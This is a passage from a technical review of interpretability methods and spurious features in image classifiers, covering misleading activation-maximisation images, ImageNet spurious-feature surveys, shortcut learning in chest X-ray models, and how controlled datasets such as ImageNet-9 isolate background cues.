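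The criticism applies to the design that Borowski and colleagues introduced. It could explain part of their result, since weakly activating photographs may make elimination easier than weakly activating synthesised images do. But they also ran a version with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Photographs still did better, at 73% against 65%, so elimination can't explain the whole difference.

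This objection is weaker for the task with covered patches. In that task, both choices were copies of one photograph, participants saw no weakly activating images, and the condition without references measured how well people did unaided. The finding that participants scored similarly with synthesised images and with photographs still holds.

Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, or to describe the feature in words, rather than to choose between two images. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so we can't tell from the results what the synthesised image contributed. The features came from six vision transformers. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from the transformer DINOv2, but its features ranked last when people had to locate them. Feeling confident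 that one understands a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether one does.

### Images that mislead

A synthesised image can also misrepresent how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small circuit to Inception V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image from a synthesis run. The circuit passes on the response of the "feather" unit for photographs and that of a doughnut unit for synthesised images. The resulting unit recognises feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

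This kind of deception requires someone to alter the network on purpose. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge altered only the example photographs used by a method that steers activation maximisation towards a concept, such as stripes. The method takes its concept vector from a linear probe trained on photographs with and without stripes. Brown and Kvinge changed the colour values in the striped photographs by at most about 3%, in a pattern calculated to shift the vector, and the synthesised images no longer looked striped.

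They measured the change with a score that is 0 for identical sets of images. Two ordinary runs with different examples differed by 0.26, while the attacked run differed from them by 1.39 and 1.34. Random noise added to the examples had almost as much effect, with differences of 1.21 and 1.14. So such an image can mislead without a deliberate attack, and poor-quality example photographs might be enough.

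Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception V1. If the synthesised image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured the similarity of the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

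Some mismatch is expected in early layers because the synthesised images have unnatural colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but argue that a good image should match in the middle layers, which others have described as responding to object parts. They tested only Olah and colleagues' method. The images in *VITAL* might match better, but that would be weak evidence in their favour, because VITAL adjusts the image until its activations resemble those of photographs.

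A mathematical argument applies to every version of activation maximisation. A perfect search would find the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, f_max and f_min. Someone who knew only those two numbers could guess their midpoint for every other image and never be wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that seeing the two images as well can't guarantee a smaller error. For any neural network unit, there is another with the same two images and the same two extreme values that responds very differently to other images.

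Two "dumbbell" units could both respond most strongly to the same image of a dumbbell with an arm, yet one might respond almost as strongly to a dumbbell on the floor and the other hardly at all. The synthesised image would be the same for both, although only the second depends on the arm. The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, and units in ordinary trained networks may be more predictable than the worst case. But it holds even for networks trained in the usual way on labelled data, so training alone does not rule out the worst case.

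Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and they advise combining them with real photographs. They add that even the combination may be unreliable, because other researchers have shown that a network can also be manipulated so that misleading photographs appear as a unit's strongest examples.

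## How common are spurious features in networks used in practice?

A few examples, such as arms on dumbbells and grass under lawn mowers, can't show how often networks learn such features. Estimating that requires going through a dataset class by class, finding the features that most influence a network's predictions, deciding which of them belong to the labelled object, and testing whether the others lead to mistakes. Groups at the University of Maryland and the University of Tübingen have each done this for ImageNet. In 36% of the classes, the Maryland group found influential features that are not part of the object. The Tübingen group counted only features that can trigger the label on their own, and found them in 23% of the classes.

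### Counting features class by class

Singla and Feizi started from a *robust* ResNet-50, trained on images with small changes calculated to fool it. Robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, but their units tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each class, Singla and Feizi took the five units in the next-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score and showed each one to five crowd workers. The workers saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it was active, and copies of the photographs altered to activate it even more. The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

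The workers then judged whether the unit was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi called the feature spurious. This vote shows only that the feature accompanies the object. A further test is needed to determine whether relying on it causes errors.

The study covered 232 classes, picked because several networks had done especially well or badly on them. The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

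*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. These shares, 13% of features and 36% of classes, are close to the smaller study's 14% and 40%, so that study's unusual choice of classes seems to have made little difference.

The counts may be too low, because they cover only five units per class and many more contribute. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, which suggests that a longer list would have included others. But the counts also include near-duplicates. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the class "groom", where four of the five units respond to almost the same photographs. The workers had marked three of these four units as spurious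 and one as core, mostly by votes of three to two.

### Adding noise to the marked regions

The crowd study describes one robust network, and hardly anyone uses robust networks in practice. To test ordinary networks, Singla and Feizi collected, for each feature, the 65 training photographs of the class that activated the unit most. They used the unit's heatmaps as masks to mark where the feature was. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the masks marked the same thing in the most and the least activating of these photographs. They then added noise to the marked region:

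x + σ(z ⊙ m).

Here x is the photograph, z is random noise, and m is the mask, with values between 0 and 1. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ sets the strength of the noise. At σ = 0.25 the photograph's contents are still easy to see, so the label shouldn't change.

The clearest result was for "drake", the male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the clean photographs. Adding noise to any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered that accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 for any one core region, such as the bird's head.

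In 34 of the 93 classes, the drop in accuracy for some spurious feature was at least 20 points larger than the drop for some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it compares the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core region. A small drop for the drake's head doesn't mean that the network ignores the duck, since it can still use the rest of the bird.

The contrast disappears in the average over classes. Singla and Feizi tested four ordinary convolutional networks, and each lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. They conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude from the same result only that it remains unclear whether the features are harmful. The masks are also imprecise, so noise meant for the water may cover part of the duck.

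The averages hide large differences between classes. The ResNet-50 recognised every clean photograph of an ostrich or a triumphal arch. With heavy noise on the spurious regions (σ = 2), it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

### Sorting photographs by their surroundings

Wang and colleagues avoided altering pictures at all. They ranked the photographs in each class by how strongly its spurious features were present, a quantity they call *spuriosity*:

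spuriosity(x) = average over i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / sᵢ.

The average is over the units marked as spurious for the class, rᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on photograph x, and μᵢ and sᵢ are that unit's mean and standard deviation over the class. In the otter class, otters in water rank highest and otters on land rank lowest. The score depends on the class because the same unit can be spurious for one class and core for another. For example, one unit that responds to flowers is spurious for "monarch butterfly" and core for "daisy".

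They then compared each network's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked test photographs of each class. All 89 networks were less accurate on the low-ranked photographs, by 10 to 30 percentage points. The gap is relevant to practice because these are real photographs, but the high-ranked and low-ranked photographs differ in more than the spurious feature. An otter on land may also be in an unusual pose or partly hidden by grass, so some of the gap may have causes other than the missing water.

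In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was instead lower on the photographs that showed the most of an accompanying feature. For "car wheel", it was on average 54.2 points lower on the photographs that showed the most of the car. The body of the car is an accompanying feature for "car wheel" but a core feature for several kinds of car, and a network that sees the whole car tends to predict the kind of car. Such confusion between classes is likely to be common, since 63.8% of the spurious features were also core features of another class.

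Whether these answers are mistakes is debatable. Wang and colleagues checked the photographs against a later set of ImageNet labels that lists every object in each photograph. In the five classes with the most strongly reversed gaps, 80% of the high-ranked photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. If a picture labelled "car wheel" shows an entire car, "car" is a reasonable answer, and the label is as much at fault as the network.

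### Photographs with the feature but without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a feature harmful if it is enough to make a network choose the label when the object is absent. A network that relies on bird feeders to recognize hummingbirds may do no harm, provided it doesn't label a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird.

Their search began with a robust ResNet-50, like the Maryland study, but they looked for combinations of units. Let ψ(x) be the list of all 2,048 units' contributions to the class score for photograph x, and ψ̄ its average over the training photographs of the class. Principal component analysis finds the directions v₁, v₂, … in which the lists vary most from photograph to photograph. All the directions are at right angles to one another, so the score splits exactly into a constant and one term for each direction:

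score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …,

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩.

The term in angle brackets is how far the photograph lies from the class average along direction vₗ, and the sum of the entries converts this distance into points of score. Because the directions are at right angles, they tend to pick out different groups of photographs within a class. For "hummingbird", one component corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training photographs. None of the five units that the Maryland method selected for this class corresponded to feeders.

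Neuhaus and colleagues synthesised an image for each of the 128 components with the most variation, starting from plain grey and raising αₗ while limiting how far the image could move from grey. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. A person then marked a component as spurious if the synthesised image mainly showed something other than the object, the five most activating training photographs all contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. The marking took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

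Synthesised images can mislead, so Neuhaus and colleagues also searched for photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures of OpenImages, a separate collection, by αₗ. Among the highest-ranked, they looked for pictures that showed the feature without the object but that the robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary convolutional networks still assigned to the class. They found between 77 and 179 such pictures for each class they illustrate.

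Graffiti alone was enough to produce the label "freight car", and eucalyptus and other plants were enough to produce "koala". All four networks classified some photographs of bees on a bird feeder as "hummingbird", even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

ImageNet's own test photographs are unlikely to reveal the freight-car error, because the dataset has no class for painted walls. It does have a class for fountains, which spray jets of water as fireboats do. Jets appear more often in the fireboat photographs than in the fountain photographs, so the networks label many fountains as fireboats. Errors like this lower test accuracy, although the overall figure doesn't show why.

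Neuhaus and colleagues used this material to build Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the spurious feature and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to give the wrong label. The Maryland search had reported no spurious feature for 46 of these classes, including "dumbbell". Spurious ImageNet therefore has 75 photographs without a dumbbell that at least two of the networks label "dumbbell", which is evidence that Google's synthesised dumbbells could not provide.

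### How this compares with masking

Real photographs avoid several problems that arise when part of a picture is covered, although covering seems a more direct test. Someone has to mark the covered region precisely. If only the object is covered, its outline remains visible, and a rectangle large enough to hide the outline also hides much of the scene. Singla and Feizi preferred noise to black patches because networks have not trained on pictures with such patches, so a drop in accuracy might only reflect the strangeness of the picture.

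Photographs that show a spurious feature without the object have a different weakness. A photograph of a feeder differs from a photograph of a hummingbird in many ways, and the network's label could depend on any of them. OpenImages also contains few hummingbird feeders, and many of the pictures that the search returned for that class showed red flowers. Masking part of an image, or swapping the background while keeping the object, changes fewer things at once. Adding noise to the water in a picture of a duck tests whether the water contributes to the label when the duck is present, while a picture of an empty feeder tests whether the feeder is enough to produce the label without the bird.

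Neuhaus and colleagues came closer to isolating the feature by removing any positive contribution of the spurious components from the class score and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. To test this, they collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings like those behind gondolas, and American flags, without using any network to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the building scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". After the change, these counts fell to three, four and zero.

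This is good evidence that the network used those components. The results on the thirty photographs are also the closest the study comes to an error rate on ordinary pictures. The rates on Spurious ImageNet would be far too high, because the dataset includes only photographs that at least two networks had already misclassified. But thirty photographs is a small sample, and the robust network is more susceptible than ordinary ones.

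### Horse pictures and chest X-rays

Such features have easily escaped notice in other datasets too. Researchers had used PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 pictures, for years before Lapuschkin and colleagues reported the source tag on its horse pictures. They found it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The Fisher-vector model's highest shares were in the lower left corner, where the tag was, while the deep network's were on the horse and rider.

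Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar heatmaps automatically. The Fisher-vector model's horse heatmaps fell into four groups: a horse with its rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other riding equipment. Using the same procedure, they found that the deep network relied on blue padding around aeroplanes, which they had missed when inspecting heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye.

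In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe the chest X-ray network that recognised hospitals. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on new X-rays from both and on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was recorded for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

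They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on the combined test set from the two hospitals it was trained on and 0.815 in Indiana. On that combined set, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, gives 0.861. The network reached only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so much of the 0.931 must have come from telling the hospitals apart.

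To confirm this, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, familiar hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
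| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. Pooling data from several hospitals did not necessarily worsen performance elsewhere. The original network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained at the NIH or Mount Sinai alone, though the margins of error are again wide.

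Removing the metal tokens would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It gave weight to the tokens, but on average 73% of the regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with near certainty. Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the issue. Another network distinguished X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted.

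### Networks trained without labels

Many image systems now build on networks that others have trained without class labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined four such networks, using a ResNet-50 version of each. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Because these networks have no class scores to explain, the researchers explained the similarity between two pictures' representations by dividing it among pairs of patches, one from each picture.

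One of the four was PubMedCLIP, which had learned to match medical images with their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive X-rays came from a public collection on GitHub, and most of the negative ones from the NIH. Overall accuracy was 88.6%. The classifier got every NIH X-ray right but gave false alarms for 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from GitHub (about ten of 25). The patches that made COVID-19 X-rays similar contained written annotations. These annotations plausibly caused the false alarms, but Kauffmann and colleagues didn't test this by removing them.

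Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP, the general network on which PubMedCLIP is based, represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. When they inserted a logo into every test photograph, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the early-layer channels that responded most to text restored accuracy with the logo to 85.0%. Since only the logo changed between the original and altered photographs, the drop is evidence that the classifier used the logo in the strict sense. In the same test, a network trained with labels lost 0.6 points. Of two networks that learn by matching differently cropped and recoloured copies of a picture, SimCLR lost 0.3 points and Barlow Twins lost none.

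The order was different for fish. Photographs of fish often show the person who caught them, and all three general networks represented such photographs as similar because of the people. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only photographs with people and balanced the classes, accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Barlow Twins, 3.6 for SimCLR and 2.7 for CLIP, compared with 2.0 for the network trained with labels. This comparison is less controlled, because photographs of anglers may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

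Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the way the networks learn. A person in the middle of a picture remains in most crops, which makes people useful for SimCLR's task, while text is useful for matching pictures with captions. Wang and colleagues infer nearly the opposite, that the training data matters far more than the training method. In their study, gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between networks, and the correlation between two networks' gaps across the classes averaged 0.69.

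Neither comparison separates the two influences cleanly. Almost all of Wang and colleagues' networks were trained on ImageNet, so the networks' training data hardly differed, and the features tested also came from a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, did better on the low-ranked photographs than the general trend predicted. This is compatible with its weakness for logos, because a network with different training data can avoid ImageNet's spurious features and have others that an ImageNet-based test doesn't detect.

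### Has the problem shrunk?

Training first on a larger dataset reduces networks' reliance on ImageNet's spurious features, but only partly. Neuhaus and colleagues scored dozens of networks on Spurious ImageNet by the chance that a network assigns a higher probability of the class to a photograph of that class than to one with only the spurious feature. A network that didn't rely on these features should score close to 1. The table compares networks trained only on the usual 1,000 classes with versions trained first on ImageNet-21k, the much larger collection that includes those classes.

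| Network | Type | 1,000 classes only | ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | convolutional | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | convolutional | 0.867 | 0.919 |
| ViT-B | transformer | 0.850 | 0.917 |
| DeiT3-S | transformer | 0.851 | 0.845 |

The larger collection usually helps, probably because it has separate labels for objects such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network has to tell them apart from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. Pretraining on two billion captioned pictures from the web did not do better. With that pretraining, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.879 and a larger vision transformer scored 0.912.

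More accurate networks tended to have higher scores, with exceptions. A ResNet-101 was more accurate than a ResNet-50 on ordinary test photographs but scored 0.748, compared with 0.851 for the ResNet-50. Neuhaus and colleagues see no strong advantage for transformers. If anything, the test probably favors them, because its photographs were chosen based on the mistakes of four convolutional networks.

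A network can also score high and still make many errors, because the score depends only on which photographs get the higher probability. For "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, the ConvNeXt-L with the larger training set scored 0.93 but labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures "quill", although none of them contained a quill. The photographs for "puck" show ice hockey with no puck visible, and they were all labelled "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues suspect that the networks never learned what a puck looks like, since it is tiny or invisible in most of the training photographs.

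These networks date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't infer from their scores how the newest image models behave. More recent work has turned from counting spurious features to locating where in the image they act. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) studied ResNets and vision transformers on five datasets, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and Waterbirds. They compared heatmaps from three networks: the network being tested, one trained to predict the suspected spurious attribute, and one trained on data with that attribute roughly balanced. They count regions as evidence of a shortcut if the tested network and the attribute network both attend to them, beyond what the balanced network explains.

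The suspected attributes were chosen in advance, so the results can't show how common such features are, but they do show that reliance on them is not confined to older convolutional designs. Within one dataset, Achara and colleagues found several patterns of shortcut regions, each of which affected a different group of pictures and had its own error rate. An average heatmap for the whole dataset would have blended these patterns together.

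## How is a dataset built to isolate one feature?

The ImageNet surveys mostly compared photographs that differed in more than one way. To isolate the effect of a single feature, called the *cue*, experimenters build a *controlled dataset* in which they set how strongly the cue correlates with the label. In a *matching* image the cue agrees with the label, and in a *conflicting* image it is associated with a different label.

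If every drake in a collection is on water, more photographs of the same kind won't reveal whether a network relies on the duck or the water. A photograph of a drake on grass or a pond without a duck would help. If two pictures differ only in that one has water where the other has grass, any difference in the network's score must come from that change. Such pairs are hard to make because most ways of changing one feature also alter something else.

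### Altering the training pictures or the test pictures

Altering the test images shows what a trained network responds to. The logo test by Kauffmann and colleagues did this, but it couldn't explain how the underlying network had come to represent logos. Learning what makes a network pick up a feature requires training several networks on datasets that differ only in how that feature is associated with the label.

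In an experiment in *DECAF* (You, 2026), networks learned to name the shape of an object in simple rendered scenes where the colour of the wall behind it was correlated with the label. The test scenes reversed this correlation. Networks that had relied on wall colour lost accuracy, unlike those that had relied on shape.

The test is necessary because a training set makes it possible for a network to learn a cue but does not guarantee that it will. *DECAF* describes another experiment, which used tables of data instead of pictures. In its training sets, a factor had the opposite effect in a second context, but some models learned to ignore the factor there instead of reversing its effect.

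### Removing counterexamples

One way to create a correlation is to throw photographs away. Take 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, with 250 of each animal indoors and 250 of each outdoors. The setting then says nothing about the animal. Now drop half of the outdoor cats and half of the indoor dogs:

| | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 250 | 125 |
| Dogs | 125 | 250 |

For a table like this, the correlation is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the two conflicting cells, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. All four totals are 375, so the correlation is

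(250 × 250 − 125 × 125) / (375 × 375) = 1/3.

A classifier that looks only at the setting gets 500 of the remaining 750 photographs right, or 67%.

The great advantage of this method is that all the pictures are real and unedited. Researchers have used it on attributes of faces. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar benchmark drawn from MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by context. In the training set, most of the dogs are outdoors and most of the cats are indoors, while all the test pictures are indoors.

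Discarding photographs makes the dataset smaller. If the experimenter keeps a share k of the conflicting photographs, the correlation is (1 − k)/(1 + k). A correlation of 0.6 leaves 625 of the 1,000 photographs, and a perfect one leaves 500. Someone also has to label the setting in every photograph beforehand. Discarding photographs can also change the distribution of other features. If indoor dogs tend to be small, dropping their photographs makes the remaining dogs larger on average, and a network may learn size instead of setting.

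### Inserting a cue

Adding a cue to existing pictures avoids the loss of data. Take 500 cats and 500 dogs, and put a small square in the corner of every picture, red standing for cats and blue for dogs. With probability p, the square gets the colour of the picture's class. Otherwise its colour is chosen by the toss of a coin, which gives the right colour half the time. The share of matching images is therefore

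p + (1 − p)/2,

or 0.8 when p = 0.6. On average, 400 pictures in each class match and 100 conflict. The correlation is (400 × 400 − 100 × 100)/(500 × 500) = 0.6, the same as p.

A classifier that uses only the square scores 80% on new pictures made in the same way, with 100% on the matching ones and 0% on the conflicting ones. A classifier that ignores the square scores about the same on both kinds. Most networks will fall somewhere in between, and overall accuracy doesn't show where. A network that gets 98% of matching pictures but only 60% of conflicting pictures right still has an overall accuracy of 90.4%.

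With more classes, a random choice matches the label less often. For K classes the matching share is p + (1 − p)/K, so with nine classes and p = 0.6 it is 64%.

Inserting a cue gives precise control over how strongly it is linked to the class, but the cue is usually artificial. A flat red square in a fixed place is much easier to detect than an arm or a patch of grass, and a network that learns the square quickly may be slower to learn the features that accompany objects in real photographs. The square may also cover part of the animal.

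### Recombining objects and backgrounds

Cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds gives a more natural cue. Waterbirds and ImageNet-9 are both built this way. The method can also help to study what a layer encodes. *Human visual cortex and deep convolutional neural network care deeply about object background* describes an experiment with identical objects on different backgrounds, in which the early layers of convolutional networks represented the background rather than the object's category.

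Pasting an object into a photograph leaves traces. The cut-out may have rough edges or a rim of its old background, and its size may reveal what it is. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, measured the effect of such traces by pasting each object back onto its own photograph. If that changed a classifier's number of correct answers by more than eight out of 800, Li excluded the classifier from the analysis. Of 20 classifiers, two failed this check on one set of pictures and six on another, so pasting alone can alter the results. The check counts only the net change, so a classifier can pass even if many of its answers changed, because new errors can cancel out new correct answers.

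A pasted scene may also look absurd. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) placed ImageNet objects on photographed scenes, textures and plain backgrounds, and asked people to judge the quality of the results.

### Rendering pictures from independent factors

A computer can also draw the whole picture, which lets the experimenter choose the object, its colour, the viewpoint and the background separately and produce every combination. In the Trifeature dataset of computer-drawn images, for example, shape, colour and texture vary independently.

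In an early study, *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell (2015) used rendered 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds to probe networks trained on ordinary photographs. They varied the object's "style", meaning which particular chair or car it was, and one other factor, such as the background colour. They then recorded a layer's activations F for every picture and subtracted the average over all pictures.

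Averaging F over all chairs that share a background colour removes the differences between chairs and leaves the part due to colour. Averaging over all colours for one chair leaves the part due to style. So the activations split into

F = F_style + F_colour + Δ,

where Δ is the remainder that the two parts can't account for separately. Because every style appears with every colour, the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

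var(F) = var(F_style) + var(F_colour) + var(Δ).

Dividing by var(F) gives each factor's share of the variation in the layer.

Aubry and Russell compared AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with a network trained to recognise places. Background colour accounted for 14.4% of the variance in AlexNet's last hidden layer and 35.1% in that of the places network. Both networks had the same design and were shown the same pictures, so the difference must come from training. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is a better clue to the type of scene than to the type of object. If so, colour would be an accompanying feature that is more worth encoding for recognising places than for recognising objects.

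These shares measure what the layers encode, and they don't establish that either network's output depends on background colour. The shares also depend on how widely each factor was varied. The renderings covered the full range of colours, and a narrower range would have made colour look less important.

Rendered images don't look like photographs, so a network may process them differently. Aubry and Russell checked this with ETH-80, a small collection of photographs of 80 objects, each from 41 viewpoints. In the renderings, the share of AlexNet's variance due to viewpoint fell from 26.4% to 15.6% between the last pooling layer and the last hidden layer. In the photographs, the share due to rotation also fell, but less, from 35.4% to 29.5%. Aubry and Russell did not do a similar check for background colour.

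### Controls

However the dataset is built, the experiment also needs an *uncorrelated version*, in which the cue is just as common but is unrelated to the label. In the example with coloured squares, p = 0 gives 250 matching and 250 conflicting pictures in each class. If a network trained on this version responds to the squares as strongly as one trained with p = 0.6, the correlation didn't cause the response.

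The versions also have to be the same size. In the removal example, 750 photographs remain, so the uncorrelated version should also have 750 instead of the original 1,000, with 187 or 188 in each cell. Otherwise a network may do worse on conflicting pictures because it has seen fewer examples.

Every class should go through the same editing. If only the cats had a square in the corner, a network could learn to detect the square itself, whatever its colour, or the faint marks left by saving an edited file. For recombined pictures, pasting an object back onto its own background, as Li did, serves the same purpose.

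Finally, each version needs several training runs, because networks start from random weights and are trained on the images in random order. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) trained every network three times in *ForAug*. The standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy was 0.1 points for a ResNet-50 and 2.3 points for a large vision transformer. A two-point difference between two single runs would therefore be meaningful for the ResNet but could easily be due to chance for the transformer.

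### The ImageNet-9 experiments

The best-known use of recombination on ImageNet comes from Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training and 450 test pictures. From these they made seven altered versions:

| Version | Object | Background |
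|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | rectangle filled with copies of a strip of background | unchanged |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next class in a fixed order |

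Xiao and colleagues took the rectangles from the boxes that annotators had drawn around ImageNet objects. They made the silhouettes and cut-outs with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and removed badly cut test pictures by hand. They did not fill the holes with a learned image generator because it might put the object back into a picture that was supposed to show only the background. For example, it might add an insect to a damaged flower because insects often sit on flowers.

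The central measure is the *background gap*, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions have pasted edges and small remnants of the old background, so the gap mostly reflects how much accuracy depends on the background fitting the class.

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version and tested it on all of them. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

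| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 14.6 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 8.2 |
| Only-BG-T | 49.1 | 45.8 | 17.1 | 50.3 |
| Larger set of unaltered pictures | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 43.6 |

The network trained on ordinary pictures correctly classified 40.5% of the backgrounds with no object in them, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Its accuracy was 32 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original pictures. It was already 12 points lower on Mixed-Same, where the background still fitted the class, so misleading backgrounds account for only the remaining 20 points, which is the background gap.

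Comparing the networks trained on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand shows most clearly what made the network learn the backgrounds. The two training sets had the same size and the same kind of editing, but only Mixed-Same linked the background to the label. The network trained on Mixed-Same had a gap of 23 points and recognised 41.6% of the bare backgrounds. The one trained on Mixed-Rand had no gap and recognised 14.6%, little better than guessing.

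Training on Mixed-Rand seems to lower accuracy on the original pictures, from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of this loss probably comes from the editing, because the network trained on Mixed-Same reached only 75.0% on the same pictures, although its backgrounds were as informative as the original ones. The difference of 1.8 points between the two networks could be due to chance, since it is small and Xiao and colleagues report only one figure for each combination.

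The Mixed-Next row shows an example of a learned cue. In that training set, a dog always appeared on the background of a bird picture, a bird on the background of a vehicle picture, and so on. The network got 78.1% right on new pictures with the same shift, but only 48.5% when the background matched the object's class. On backgrounds with no object it scored 8.2%, which is below chance, as expected if it had learned to name the class before the background's own.

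The background-only pictures still contain some information about the object. A network trained only on objects against black had never seen an informative background, but it classified about 23% of these pictures correctly. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the rectangle, which shows how large the missing object was. A small part of the 40.5% may therefore also reflect object size.

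The last row of the table shows why datasets must be equal in size. Training on about four times as many unaltered pictures raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 53.6% to 75.6%, a larger gain than training on Mixed-Rand itself produced. The gap shrank much less, to 14.3 points.

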